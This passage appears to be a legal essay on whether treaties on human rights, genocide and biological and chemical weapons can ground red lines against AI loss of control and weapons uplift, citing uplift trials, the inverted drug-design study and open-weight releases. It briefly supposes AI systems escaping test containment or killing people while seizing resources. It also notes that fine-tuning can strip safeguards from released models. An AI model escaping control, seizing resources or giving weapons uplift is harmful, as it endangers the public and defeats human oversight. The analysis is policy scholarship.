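The convention's exclusions matter a good deal for loss of control. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. A test from which a model might escape should fall under that exception, but a developer confident in its containment would argue otherwise.

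The Council of Europe's AI convention prohibits no AI system or use. Under article 16, the Council asks each government to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that made the assessment and decided against a ban would have complied. Because the article concerns uses of AI, it fits a ban on mass surveillance better than a ban on developing self-replicating AI.

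### Whether extinction would be genocide

Some lawyers think existing law already goes further. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) mainly discuss whether people could still switch off dangerous AI systems that had legal rights. They also invoke the ban on genocide and conclude that states must protect humans from AI "as individuals, as members of communities, and as a species".

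The duty to prevent genocide is an attractive basis for AI red lines because it is unusually demanding. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the ICJ held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it once it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. This duty applies wherever the state has influence, including beyond its borders. The court found that Serbia had breached the duty by failing to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, but did not find that Serbia had committed genocide itself. States can also sue over genocide against another country's people, as The Gambia did when it sued Myanmar. However, the United States and China have reservations to the clause that gives the ICJ jurisdiction.

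Applied to AI, the argument needs four premises.

1. Human extinction would destroy every national, ethnic, racial and religious group.
2. States must prevent genocide whoever commits it.
3. An AI system that killed everyone would be committing genocide.
4. Governments already know, or should know, that there is a serious risk of this.

The first premise is clearly true. The second is true of human perpetrators, because the 1948 Genocide Convention covers private individuals as well as officials. The fourth depends on evidence that the harm is foreseeable, and that evidence is stronger for serious harm than for extinction.

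The third premise fails in most scenarios. Genocide requires an intent to destroy one of those four kinds of group, in whole or in part, "as such". A company that trains a model despite a known chance of disaster is reckless, but it does not intend to destroy anyone. If the system killed people while taking over resources for some other goal, their deaths would be a side effect.

The claim is strongest for a system that deliberately set out to exterminate humanity. An intent to kill everyone includes an intent to kill every member of every group, and it would be strange if the law protected each people separately but not all of them together. However, the words "as such" require the perpetrator to target people for belonging to the group, and this system would target them for being human. Humanity is not on the list of protected groups, and the drafters deliberately kept that list short,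 leaving out political groups that a 1946 General Assembly resolution had included. International law also has no way to attribute criminal intent to a machine, and Alexander and Simon do not explain how to meet the intent requirement.

A further problem is that no one would be left to seek a remedy after an extinction. A state's duty to prevent genocide begins before any genocide occurs, but the ICJ held that the state breaches this duty only if genocide takes place.

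The claim is much stronger when a human intends the atrocity. If a government learned that an extremist group was using a model to design a pathogen against an ethnic minority, it would have to use whatever influence it had to try to stop the group, including its power over the company that ran the model. This supports restricting AI help with biological weapons in that case, but it has little to do with loss of control over AI.

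Crimes against humanity include extermination and, unlike genocide, do not require a protected group. But they require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians and a perpetrator who knows about it, and a company that loses control of its model by accident has not launched an attack. In 2028 and 2029, states are due to negotiate a treaty on preventing and punishing these crimes. They could in theory widen the definition, though nothing suggests they intend to do so for AI.

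### Whether a peremptory norm already forbids the risk

A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, is a rule from which no state may depart, even by treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a rule has this status only if the international community of states as a whole accepts that no departure is permitted. If such a norm prohibited creating a risk of human extinction, it would be very close to a red line, because governments could not set it aside for economic growth or military advantage.

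The argument could start from the ban on genocide, which Alexander and Simon rightly call *jus cogens*, but the problem of intent would remain. Peremptory status only makes a rule harder to override and does not widen the definition of genocide.

The right to life is a better starting point. The UN Human Rights Committee says article 6 contains "peremptory and non-derogable obligations". It also treats killing as arbitrary if it is unreasonable, disproportionate or unpredictable, and accepts that a state can violate article 6 before anyone dies. A supporter of red lines could argue from this that nothing is more arbitrary than risking the lives of people who have not agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from it.

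That is a serious moral argument, and its first legal step is plausible. The International Law Commission's 2022 list of peremptory norms includes the bans on genocide, torture and slavery but not the right to life. But the commission did not mean the list to be complete, and few governments would claim a right to kill arbitrarily.

The ban on arbitrary killing is difficult to extend from killing to risk, and from the state to a company. It restrains the state's own agents. A government that licenses a private laboratory has at most failed to protect people, and nobody has shown that the whole duty to protect is peremptory. What that duty requires depends on what is reasonable and affordable, and the UN Human Rights Committee accepts that a public emergency can affect the scope of the measures required. A peremptory rule allows no departures, so it would be odd for its demands to change with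 a state's budget.

A state that built such a system itself would be more exposed legally, since its own agents would be creating the danger. Even then, supporters would have to show that states as a whole accept an absolute ban on creating catastrophic risk. There is strong evidence that they do not, because nine countries keep nuclear arsenals that could kill a large part of humanity by accident, and the ICJ could not find a complete ban even on using nuclear weapons. The claim about AI is unproved for now, and a court could not accept it unless states changed their position.

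### A ban or a duty to regulate

Human rights law contains absolute prohibitions, such as the ban on torture, but they mostly govern what states do to people. When the danger comes from a company, the state usually has a duty to regulate, investigate and provide a remedy, and it can choose how. After a violation, the UN Human Rights Committee requires full reparation, which could include compensation for the families of patients who died when a hospital's systems failed.

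As with the no-harm rule, the duty to protect life could still require a ban if nothing less would be adequate. The *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment suggests that a court would fault a government for having no effective limits much more readily than it would order a particular ban. The people bringing the case would also have to show that milder measures were inadequate, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

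The committee's formula for autonomous weapons avoids that problem because it says a weapon should not be developed until someone has established that its use would be lawful. The committee could apply the same formula to AI systems that might escape human control by issuing a new general comment, without waiting for a treaty. States could ignore the comment, as some already ignore the committee's view of nuclear weapons, but courts could cite it when deciding what article 6 requires. A government that licensed such a system anyway would at least have to explain why it believed the system was safe.

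## What the biological and chemical weapons conventions forbid when AI is used

A red line on AI help with biological and chemical weapons has a stronger legal basis than one on loss of control, because states have already banned these weapons outright, in peace as well as in war. The BWC has 189 parties, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), and the CWC has 193. But diplomats drafted both treaties with laboratories, factories and bombs in mind. The treaties clearly cover a government that uses AI to help make a weapon, but it is much less clear how far they apply to the company that built the AI.

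### The operative words

In article I of each treaty, states promise never to do certain things "in any circumstances" (BWC) or "under any circumstances" (CWC). This is about as close to a red line as treaty language gets. Four sets of provisions matter most for AI.

| Subject | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Substances | Article I: biological agents and toxins whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" | Article II: toxic chemicals and their precursors, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" and in suitable types and quantities |
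| Hardware | Article I: weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", or in war | Article II: munitions and devices, plus equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with" their employment |
| Helping others | Article III: no assistance "in any way" to "any State, group of States or international organizations" that seeks such weapons | Article I(1)(d): a state must not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids |
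| Private conduct | Article IV: "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention | Article VII: a state must forbid people and companies "any activity prohibited to a State Party", and pass criminal laws |

Both conventions ban the development of weapons, so they apply well before a usable weapon exists. Neither defines "development" or sets a line between it and research. This matters for AI because a chemist can now do much of the design work on a computer before handling any chemicals. A government that orders the design of an agent for use in war has probably begun to develop it, since design is part of developing almost anything. Studying which molecules are toxic in order to protect factory workers does not count as developing a weapon.

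### The general purpose criterion

Both conventions define the banned substances by their intended use, an approach lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but German troops also used it as a weapon near Ypres. A chemical plant may lawfully hold hundreds of tonnes of it, while a single cylinder is a chemical weapon if its owner intends to release it on a village. Doctors inject minute amounts of botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms. No medical use would explain a government holding kilograms of it, so the quantity would itself be evidence of the government's purpose.

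The CWC also contains lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. The schedules don't define what counts as a chemical weapon, so a chemical missing from all of them can still be one. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian intelligence officer in Salisbury in 2018 was not on the schedules at the time, but it was a chemical weapon because the attackers meant it to kill. States added four entries to the strictest schedule in 2020.

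AI models can propose molecules that are not on any list. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the CWC. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a group of experts warns that thousands of possible relatives of known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. An inspector working from the schedules might miss such a chemical, but if anyone made it as a weapon, the CWC's definition of a chemical weapon would cover any amount of it.

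The method of production does not matter either. The BWC covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and the CWC uses nearly the same words for chemicals. The parties to the BWC review the treaty at a conference roughly every five years, and in 2011 they reaffirmed that article I covers artificially created or altered agents and applies to developments in every relevant field of science. Duncan (2017), a British minister, told Parliament that the 2016 conference had also agreed that the article applies to scientific developments. A state that uses AI to make a pathogen for war therefore breaches the BWC just as it would if it used textbooks and a team of microbiologists.

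NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a paper written for a biosecurity competition, argues that new technology, including AI, is outpacing the BWC's definition and creating an "accountability vacuum". This seems wrong about pathogens, because negotiators wrote the definition to outlast particular techniques. The argument is more persuasive about things that are not pathogens, such as an AI model.

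### Equipment that uses an agent and software that designs one

The BWC bans equipment designed to *use* an agent for hostile purposes, such as a spray tank that fits under an aircraft. A model that helps design an agent is used at a much earlier stage. Fermenters are also used before that point, to grow the agent, and the BWC does not ban them as equipment. Breweries and vaccine makers own them too, but a fermenter full of anthrax bacteria grown for war would be strong evidence of a breach.

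The CWC's wording is even narrower, since the equipment must be directly connected with munitions or devices. Other provisions require states to destroy or convert the plants that made chemical weapons, but a language model would be hard to classify as one.

If engineers trained a model to steer drones that spread an agent over a town, the model would plainly be part of a system designed to use the agent. A general-purpose model is different, because developers build it for thousands of tasks, and its ability to perform a hostile one does not show that they designed it for that purpose.

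A lawyer could argue that a model trained solely to design pathogens for attack is also banned equipment. This would fit the treaty's aim, but it requires reading "designed to use" as "designed to make". The argument is rarely necessary, since a government that builds such a model is probably already developing the weapon, which the treaty bans.

### Whom a state must not help

Article III of the BWC forbids states to transfer banned items "to any recipient whatsoever", but its ban on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. Negotiators in the early 1970s mostly had government weapons programmes in mind. Twenty years later, the CWC's negotiators chose the word "anyone" for its ban on assistance. A government that taught a terrorist group to make nerve agent would therefore clearly breach article I(1)(d) of the CWC, whereas the BWC's assistance clause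 does not mention such groups as recipients of help with growing a pathogen.

Later agreements have narrowed this gap. In 2011 the BWC Review Conference described article III as comprehensive enough to cover "any recipient whatsoever at the international, national or sub-national levels". The BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reprints this wording from the final document of 2006. The wording does not amend the treaty, but it carries legal weight as a later agreement on how to read it.

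The sentence may extend the assistance clause or only confirm the transfer clause. The wider reading has some support because the parties were describing article III as a whole. The BWC Implementation Support Unit also summarises the article as a duty not to help "anyone else" acquire biological weapons, but the unit is a small office that supports the parties' meetings, and its paraphrase cannot change their obligations. The narrower reading has support because "recipient" is the transfer clause's own word, and someone who gets advice over the telephone does not obviously receive a banned item.

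The wider reading would probably prevail against a government that deliberately trained terrorists, because few other governments would defend this on the ground that terrorists are not a state. It is a weaker basis for objecting to a government that merely tolerates a risky AI product, because that government has not helped anyone in particular. The more natural complaint is that it failed to prevent something.

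### From governments to companies

Both conventions reach companies only through national law, and they differ in what that law must cover.

Article VII of the CWC requires each state to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, including assisting anyone, in any way, with a chemical weapon. An AI company that knowingly helped a customer make nerve agent should therefore be committing a crime in every country that has implemented the CWC properly. A state must also apply its criminal law to its own citizens abroad.

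Article IV of the BWC requires governments to prevent the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of biological weapons, but it doesn't mention assistance. A government may still need to outlaw assistance to prevent those five activities, but it has more choice about how. The United States, for instance, punishes anyone who knowingly assists "a foreign state or any organization" with biological weapons, but leaves help for a lone attacker to the general law on accomplices. The 2011 BWC Review Conference called on all parties to adopt criminal laws, but it only noted the value of national measures for the wider aim of preventing "anyone" from developing or acquiring such weapons.

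The duty to prevent is probably a duty of due diligence, since no state can prevent every crime. The words "any necessary measures" suggest that a state must make a considerable effort, and Security Council Resolution 1540 gives every state related duties concerning private groups. But neither convention specifies what a government must require of an AI developer, so most difficult cases depend on which measures were necessary and who knew what.

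### A state programme uses a chatbot

Suppose officers at a secret military laboratory use a foreign company's chatbot to solve problems in producing a nerve agent. The state breaches article I of the CWC, because the purpose is hostile, the officers know it, and their conduct counts as the state's own. The breach does not depend on whether the chatbot supplied the crucial idea or only repeated published information. If the chatbot refused to answer or answered wrongly, the work would go more slowly, but the state would still be developing a chemical weapon.

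The company's legal position depends on what it knew. The officers presumably did not identify themselves and may have posed as pesticide chemists, in which case the company helped them unknowingly. Neither convention specifies what a helper must know. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ held that a state is not complicit in genocide unless it at least knew of the perpetrators' intent. A court would probably require similar knowledge for weapons, and a company that thought it was answering pesticide chemists would not have it.

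If the company's security staff then traced the account to the laboratory and the company's managers kept the customer, the company would be assisting knowingly. Its home state should have a law against this and enforce it. The company's conduct alone would not put that state in breach of the ban on assistance, because the company acts for itself. But the state could breach article VII by having no such law or by ignoring what the company reported.

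If the weapon were a pathogen instead of a nerve agent, the foreign military's breach of the BWC would be equally clear. The home state would have a stronger defence, because article IV does not mention assistance and the weapon would be made in another country. Its best argument would be that the only thing it could have prohibited on its own territory was a conversation.

### A drug-design tool built for medicine

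Drug companies use AI models to find molecules that could treat a disease without poisoning the patient. The OPCW describes a much-cited 2022 study in which Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues changed the settings of one such commercial model. The model then generated tens of thousands of molecules predicted to be very toxic, including some related to known warfare agents.

The researchers made none of the molecules, and predictions of toxicity can be wrong. They possessed no toxic chemical and intended to warn other scientists, not to attack anyone, so they had no chemical weapon under article II. The general purpose criterion works well here, because a ban on models that *can* propose poisons would also cover the models companies use to avoid poisons.

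An extremist could run the same search as a first step towards an attack. His hostile purpose would bring him much closer to developing a weapon, but whether a list of predicted molecules was enough for a criminal offence would depend on national law. In many countries prosecutors would rely on laws against attempts, conspiracy or preparing terrorism. The company that made the tool would have done nothing wrong if it sold the software for medical research and had no reason to suspect him.

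The working group is concerned about services that let people submit designs without checking who they are. The CWC does not explicitly require checks on a software company's customers. Article VI requires states to ensure that toxic chemicals are developed and used only for permitted purposes, and a government could reasonably decide that this requires customer checks. Another government could decide that controls on the chemicals are enough, and it would be hard to prove it wrong before an incident occurred.

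### The chemical weapons experts' report

The OPCW report of March 2026 is the most detailed official study of these problems for chemical weapons. The OPCW's director-general set up a working group of 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board, universities and industry. The group worked through 2025, met in The Hague and Shanghai, and heard 26 presentations.

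The experts found that AI is already changing areas of chemistry that matter to the CWC. Making warfare agents used to require practical knowledge that chemists acquired over years, as well as specialised equipment and ingredients that were hard to buy. AI tools can now help plan a synthesis and choose its conditions. The experts concluded that this lowers technical barriers and shortens planning, though they gave no figure for how much easier an attack becomes. Buying the ingredients and handling them safely remain separate obstacles.

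Automated laboratories could also reduce those obstacles. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and the provider's machines carry them out. A RAND study that the OPCW cites identified 15 organisations offering this service. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment. A customer could in principle have a substance made without handling chemicals or buying equipment, so authorities who watch for suspicious purchases would see only part of the activity.

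A cloud laboratory faces more legal risk than the developer of an AI model because it physically produces the chemical, and production is one of the activities named in both treaties. Whether the product is a weapon depends on its purpose, and the laboratory may not know what its customer intends. But a government that has to ensure toxic chemicals are used lawfully can hardly ignore cloud laboratories that make them.

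The experts define "misuse" more broadly than the treaty's prohibition, including harm from ignorance, mistakes and excessive trust in a model's output. A chemist who follows bad advice and accidentally makes something poisonous may have broken safety law, but has not made a chemical weapon, because there was no hostile purpose.

They made 16 recommendations. Those that directly concern misuse include keeping a list of companies that offer AI synthesis tools, paying special attention to services that do not check their users, and agreeing on warning signs for national authorities to look for. These signs could include unusual patterns of queries and anonymous access for sensitive requests. Eight recommendations concern the OPCW's own tools and staff, including software for processing declarations, a secure chatbot and training simulations for inspectors. They did not recommend that states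 prohibit any type of model.

That restraint partly reflects the OPCW's limited powers. The working group acknowledges that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, although it thinks the OPCW could contribute to certification standards. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif's presentation of the findings, describes the analysis as purely scientific and technical, and leaves political considerations to the director-general and the parties. The report is therefore good evidence of what governments can foresee, but it does not settle what the CWC requires of them.

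### What trials of uplift have found

The best way to measure uplift is to compare people who use an AI model with a control group that has only internet access. A model's test score is at best indirect evidence. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), for example, consists of 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen for their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent and outperformed 94 percent of the experts. The result shows that the model had rare practical knowledge, but not that a beginner could use it.

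Anthropic tested uplift more directly before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In a small trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the company's system card, those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had a version of the model without its safeguards scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. These scores are for written plans, and an attacker's chance of success may not rise by the same factor. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stricter protection, and released it under stronger security and safeguards than its earlier models.

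A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Beginners with models beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert results.

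*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found a different result for laboratory work. In a randomised trial, 153 beginners attempted practical tasks between June and August 2025. Of those with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

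Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result still suggests that lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle for beginners in mid-2025. But models have improved greatly since then, and automated laboratories could take over some of the work the beginners found hard, so the result gives little reassurance about the models of late 2026.

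All four studies concern biology, and for good reasons none tested whether anyone could make a weapon. They matter legally mainly because a government can now hardly say that nobody had warned it, although it can still argue about which measures are necessary.

### A developer knows that its model gives uplift

Suppose a company's own trial shows that its model substantially improves people's ability to make biological or chemical weapons, and the company sells access anyway. The company's purpose is to make money from ordinary users, almost none of whom want a weapon. It knows the model could help the few who do, but it has no particular customer in mind.

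This general knowledge is probably not enough to establish that the company gave assistance under article I(1)(d) of the CWC or the national laws that implement it. Courts do not usually treat a shop that sells fertiliser as an accomplice to every bombing, even though the shop knows that somebody might make a bomb from it. The company could also respond that it tested the model, trained it to refuse dangerous requests and watched for misuse. A developer that skipped these steps because they cost too much would have a weaker defence, but being careless is still different from knowingly helping.

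The case changes if the company learns of a specific plan. Its monitoring system might flag a customer who asks about producing a toxin and mentions a crowded railway station. If a manager reads the conversation and lets the model keep helping, the company knows the purpose and assists it. Turning off the monitoring to avoid finding out could also count as knowledge in some legal systems, under doctrines of wilful blindness.

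The company's home state has a duty to act before the company itself becomes guilty. Under article IV of the BWC, a state must take necessary measures to prevent people on its territory from developing biological weapons, even if it has not yet identified anyone doing so. If a government institute tested the model and received the trial results, the government would also know about the uplift. It would then be hard for the government to defend doing nothing, but easier to defend requiring safeguards, secure storage and reports of suspicious use, even if a stricter government would have refused to allow the release.

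The conventions prohibit biological and chemical weapons and require states to prevent them, but a state can choose safeguards that work most of the time. They do not require that an AI model never help with such weapons, as the Global Call's behavioural red line would.

### A company publishes a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that gives people some help in making biological or chemical weapons. Users can remove many of its safeguards by training the model further, and the company cannot see what they do or recall the copies.

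The transfer clause in the BWC covers transfers to "any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly", but only of agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery. An AI model is a file of numbers, so the clause would cover it only if it counted as equipment, which is doubtful for a model built for general use. The assistance clauses cover help given "in any way", which could include software. They are harder to apply to an AI company because it helps all its users at once and knows nothing about any one of them.

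Both treaties also protect peaceful science. Article X of the BWC requires states to facilitate the exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes, and the CWC has a similar provision. The BWC Review Conference repeated in 2011 that states should not use article III to restrict transfers of knowledge and technology for purposes the treaty allows. A company could therefore argue that publishing its model is much like publishing a textbook.

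The same conference asked states to ensure that transfers relevant to the BWC go ahead "only when the intended use is for purposes not prohibited". Open release of a model does not fit a system of approval by intended use, because an export official can ask the buyer of a fermenter what it is for, but nobody can ask everyone who downloads a model. The textbook comparison also becomes weaker as models improve, since a textbook cannot answer questions about why an experiment failed.

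If the company did not mean to help an attacker, it has probably not breached the national laws that implement either treaty's ban. The home state's duty to prevent is the more promising basis for restricting the release. Because nobody can withdraw published weights, a state that thinks prevention is necessary has to act before release, for instance by requiring tests and barring publication above some level of uplift. The text of article IV would support such a law, but it is much harder to argue that the article already requires one for a model whose uplift is small or uncertain.

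### An army trains a defensive model

Suppose an army trains a model on data about dangerous pathogens to predict new threats and help design vaccines. Article I binds the state directly in this case, without the need for national law. Both conventions allow protective purposes, and a government may even keep small amounts of a dangerous agent to test its vaccines and detectors.

A model that predicts which changes make a pathogen more dangerous produces information an attacker would want. The OPCW faces the same difficulty with chemicals. Its experts recommend using AI to explore chemicals closely related to known warfare agents, including possible new ways to make them, so inspectors can prepare. The purpose is protective, but the results would be extremely sensitive.

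Under the BWC, a state can cite an agent's type and quantity to show that its purpose is peaceful. An AI prediction has no quantity, so other governments would have to infer its purpose from other evidence. Work on vaccines, published safety rules and the involvement of civilian scientists would support a claim of peaceful purpose, while secret work on spreading the agent would undermine it. States already exchange annual reports on their biological defence programmes, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit counted a record 113 reports covering 2024.

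The army would find it hardest to justify a model that works out how best to disperse a pathogen. Article I includes an exception for protective purposes in its part on agents and toxins, but not in its part on weapons and equipment. In 2001, journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, without filling it with a live pathogen. American officials considered this lawful because they were studying a threat. Critics replied that the bomblet was designed for hostile use, whoever built it. A simulation of the same bomblet would be easier to justify, since nobody would have built a device, but it would raise similar suspicions.

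The state's purpose also does not limit what someone else could do with a stolen model. A thief could use the weights to plan an attack, and the state would face questions about how well it had protected them. In 2011 the BWC Review Conference called for laws to prevent people from removing agents and toxins from laboratories without permission. It did not mention data or software, so an army that secured its agents and toxins but left its model on a poorly secured server could say that it had followed that advice exactly.

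## Whether those conventions could absorb an AI red line

Governments could try to extend the BWC and the CWC to cover what a developer must do before releasing a model, instead of negotiating a new treaty on AI uplift. The ways of extending them differ greatly in how many governments have to agree.

| Route | Who has to agree | Time | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding at a BWC review conference | The parties taking part, by consensus | Conferences meet about every five years, next in 2027 | The 1996 statement that use violates Article I |
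| Amendment to the BWC | At least 95 of the 189 parties; it binds only those that accept it | No deadline | Iran's 1996 proposal to ban use expressly, never adopted |
| Amendment to the CWC | At least 97 of the 193 parties with none voting against, then ratification by all that voted in favour | No deadline | None |
| Change to a CWC annex | No party objects to the Executive Council's recommendation; otherwise the annual conference decides | About 20 months in the precedent | The Novichok nerve agents, added in 2019 |
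| Matching national laws and export controls | Each government separately | Varies by country | The Australia Group's control lists |
| Security Council resolution | Nine of 15 members and no veto | About seven months in the precedent | Resolution 1540 of 2004 |

### The understanding of 1996

Article I of the BWC does not mention the use of biological weapons, and many states had kept a right to retaliate with them under the Geneva Protocol. The BWC's parties dealt with this at their fourth review conference without changing the treaty. In the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996), they declared that any use inconsistent with peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation of Article I" and called reservations about retaliation "totally incompatible" with the ban. The reasoning was easy to accept, because nobody can use a biological weapon without first acquiring or keeping one.

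Such a statement has legal weight under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account later agreements between the parties about its meaning or application. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a conference of the parties can make such an agreement by consensus, if the parties actually agree on the substance.

Fewer than 80 of the nearly 140 parties took part in the 1996 BWC Review Conference, according to its *Summary Records of Plenary Meetings* (1996). The conference adopted the final document without objection. Later conferences repeated the statement on use, so the absent governments had several chances to disagree.

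An objection would have mattered more. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the ICJ declined to treat resolutions that Japan had not supported as an agreement on the meaning of the whaling convention. This limits what states could achieve under the CWC, whose parties can decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails. In December 2021 they adopted, by 85 votes to 10, an understanding that police may not spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system. States could pass an understanding on AI in the same way, but governments that voted against it could say they had never agreed to that reading of the treaty.

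The 1996 declaration also contains a less famous statement that may be a closer precedent for AI. The parties declared that releasing harmful pathogens in open-air experiments, without a peaceful justification, is inconsistent with Article I. This applied a general ban to one kind of research. They could similarly declare that training a model to design pathogens for an attack breaches the treaty, even if no one has grown the pathogen.

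### A draft understanding on AI

Suppose a government proposed these four sentences for the review conference in 2027.

| Draft sentence | Closest basis in the BWC | Interpretation or addition? |
|---|---|---|
| "Article I applies to the development of biological weapons with the help of artificial intelligence." | Article I covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production" | Interpretation |
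| "A State Party violates Article III if it knowingly provides an AI system to help any recipient make such weapons." | The ban on assistance "in any way", read with the statement that Article III covers "any recipient whatsoever" | Interpretation, though it settles a real doubt about help for terrorists |
| "Necessary measures under Article IV include measures to prevent AI systems from giving substantial help with such weapons." | The duty to take "any necessary measures" | Probably interpretation, if states may choose the measures |
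| "States Parties shall prohibit the release of an AI system until an independent body has found that it gives no substantial help with such weapons." | No provision on testing, release or independent bodies | Addition |

The sentence on Article I would change very little. The sentence on necessary measures would change more, because a government that accepted it could no longer argue that the BWC leaves the regulation of AI developers entirely to its discretion. There is some precedent for specifying measures this way. In 1996 the parties noted the importance of laws on the physical protection of laboratories, which Article IV does not mention either.

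The sentence on release comes closest to what campaigners mean by a red line, but it would be very hard to present as an interpretation, because an interpretation explains what a treaty already required. Governments that accepted it on those terms would be admitting that they had breached the BWC whenever they let a company release a capable model without an independent finding. Few governments with AI companies would sign that. The parties could try to avoid this by stating that the duty applies only from a future date, but then they would plainly be creating a new duty.

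They could instead write that states "should" require such a finding. They used the same wording in 1996, when they stated that transfers "should be authorized" only for permitted purposes. A recommendation would not forbid anyone to release a model, but it could influence what counts as due diligence, as other non-binding standards can. A government that had agreed to the recommendation and then ignored it would have a weak defence after a disaster.

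Negotiators would also have to decide what "substantial help" means. Uplift trials so far have measured different tasks and reached very different results, so a threshold based on one kind of test might miss a model that was dangerous in another way. It may be better to leave the threshold to an expert body that can revise it than to fix it at a conference that meets every five years.

### Amendments and the Novichok precedent

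An amendment could include the sentence on release as a new duty, but amendments are hard to secure. In 1996 Iran proposed adding "use" to the BWC's title and to Article I. The other parties agreed to circulate the proposal and to tell the treaty's depositaries whether they thought an amendment was needed, but no amendment has followed in the thirty years since.

One difficulty is that a proposal to amend a treaty can suggest that the existing text falls short. If states had formally voted down a ban on use, a government might have argued that the BWC permitted use. A failed amendment on AI assistance would likewise give companies and governments an argument that Article III does not cover such assistance, so supporters would be wise to secure an agreed understanding first.

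Amendments to the BWC also bind only the parties that accept them. If 95 states accepted a duty to test models and the United States and China did not, the amendment would enter into force without covering most of the leading developers. CWC amendments avoid this split because they bind every party once in force, but any party can block one by voting against it.

The CWC has a faster procedure for changing its annexes on "administrative or technical" matters. After the Salisbury poisoning, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed in October 2018 to add Novichok agents to the schedules, and Russia made its own proposal. The parties adopted both by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020. Most of the new entries cover whole families of related chemicals. This helps against AI-assisted design, because a slightly different molecule suggested by a model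 would still fall under the family entry.

States could use this procedure to list dangerous chemicals that AI models discover, but could hardly use it to list the models themselves, because a schedule contains chemicals and a ban on releasing software would be much more than a technical change. The procedure is also slow by the standards of AI companies.

### National laws and export controls

The countries that host major AI companies could pass national laws requiring the same tests for biological and chemical uplift. These laws could cover most frontier models without a decision by the parties to the BWC or the Chemical Weapons Convention. They could also define the testing duty precisely and punish companies directly, which no understanding under the BWC would do. But any legislature could repeal its law, and a government worried about foreign competitors would be tempted to enforce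 it leniently.

Export controls are an existing example of matching national laws. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among 42 countries and the EU, has coordinated controls on chemical exports since 1985 and later added biological ones. Its members agree on lists of goods, software and technology, and each member decides on its own licences. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) explain in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* that exporters generally have to know their customers and what the product is for. A government can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or buyer.

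Officials could add AI models to such lists if they found a workable technical description. The United States tried using the amount of computing that went into training. In January 2025 it introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. The amount of computing is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of biological risk, since a small model trained on data about viruses could give more help with a pathogen than a much larger chatbot.

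Export controls have two larger gaps. They usually exempt information in the public domain, and the American rule exempted published weights, so a company might avoid the controls by publishing its model's weights. They also regulate transfers across borders, whereas a red line on uplift must also cover customers in the developer's own country. For the most part, export controls could support a rule on release but not replace it.

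### Resolution 1540

The Security Council has already imposed duties about weapons on every state without a treaty. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution on proliferation, and it adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004. The resolution requires states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, "in particular for terrorist purposes". It also requires them to outlaw assistance with such attempts, which fills the gap in Article IV of the BWC. An AI company that knowingly helped a terrorist group make a pathogen should therefore be committing a crime in every country.

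The resolution also requires controls on "related materials", which include technology that could be used to design such weapons. The technology must be covered by relevant treaties or arrangements, or appear on a national control list. A government that put certain AI models on its list would therefore have to control them under the resolution. A government that did not list them could argue that it had no such duty. It would still have to maintain "appropriate effective" laws against the weapons themselves, but the resolution does not specify what would be effective against someone who gets advice from a chatbot.

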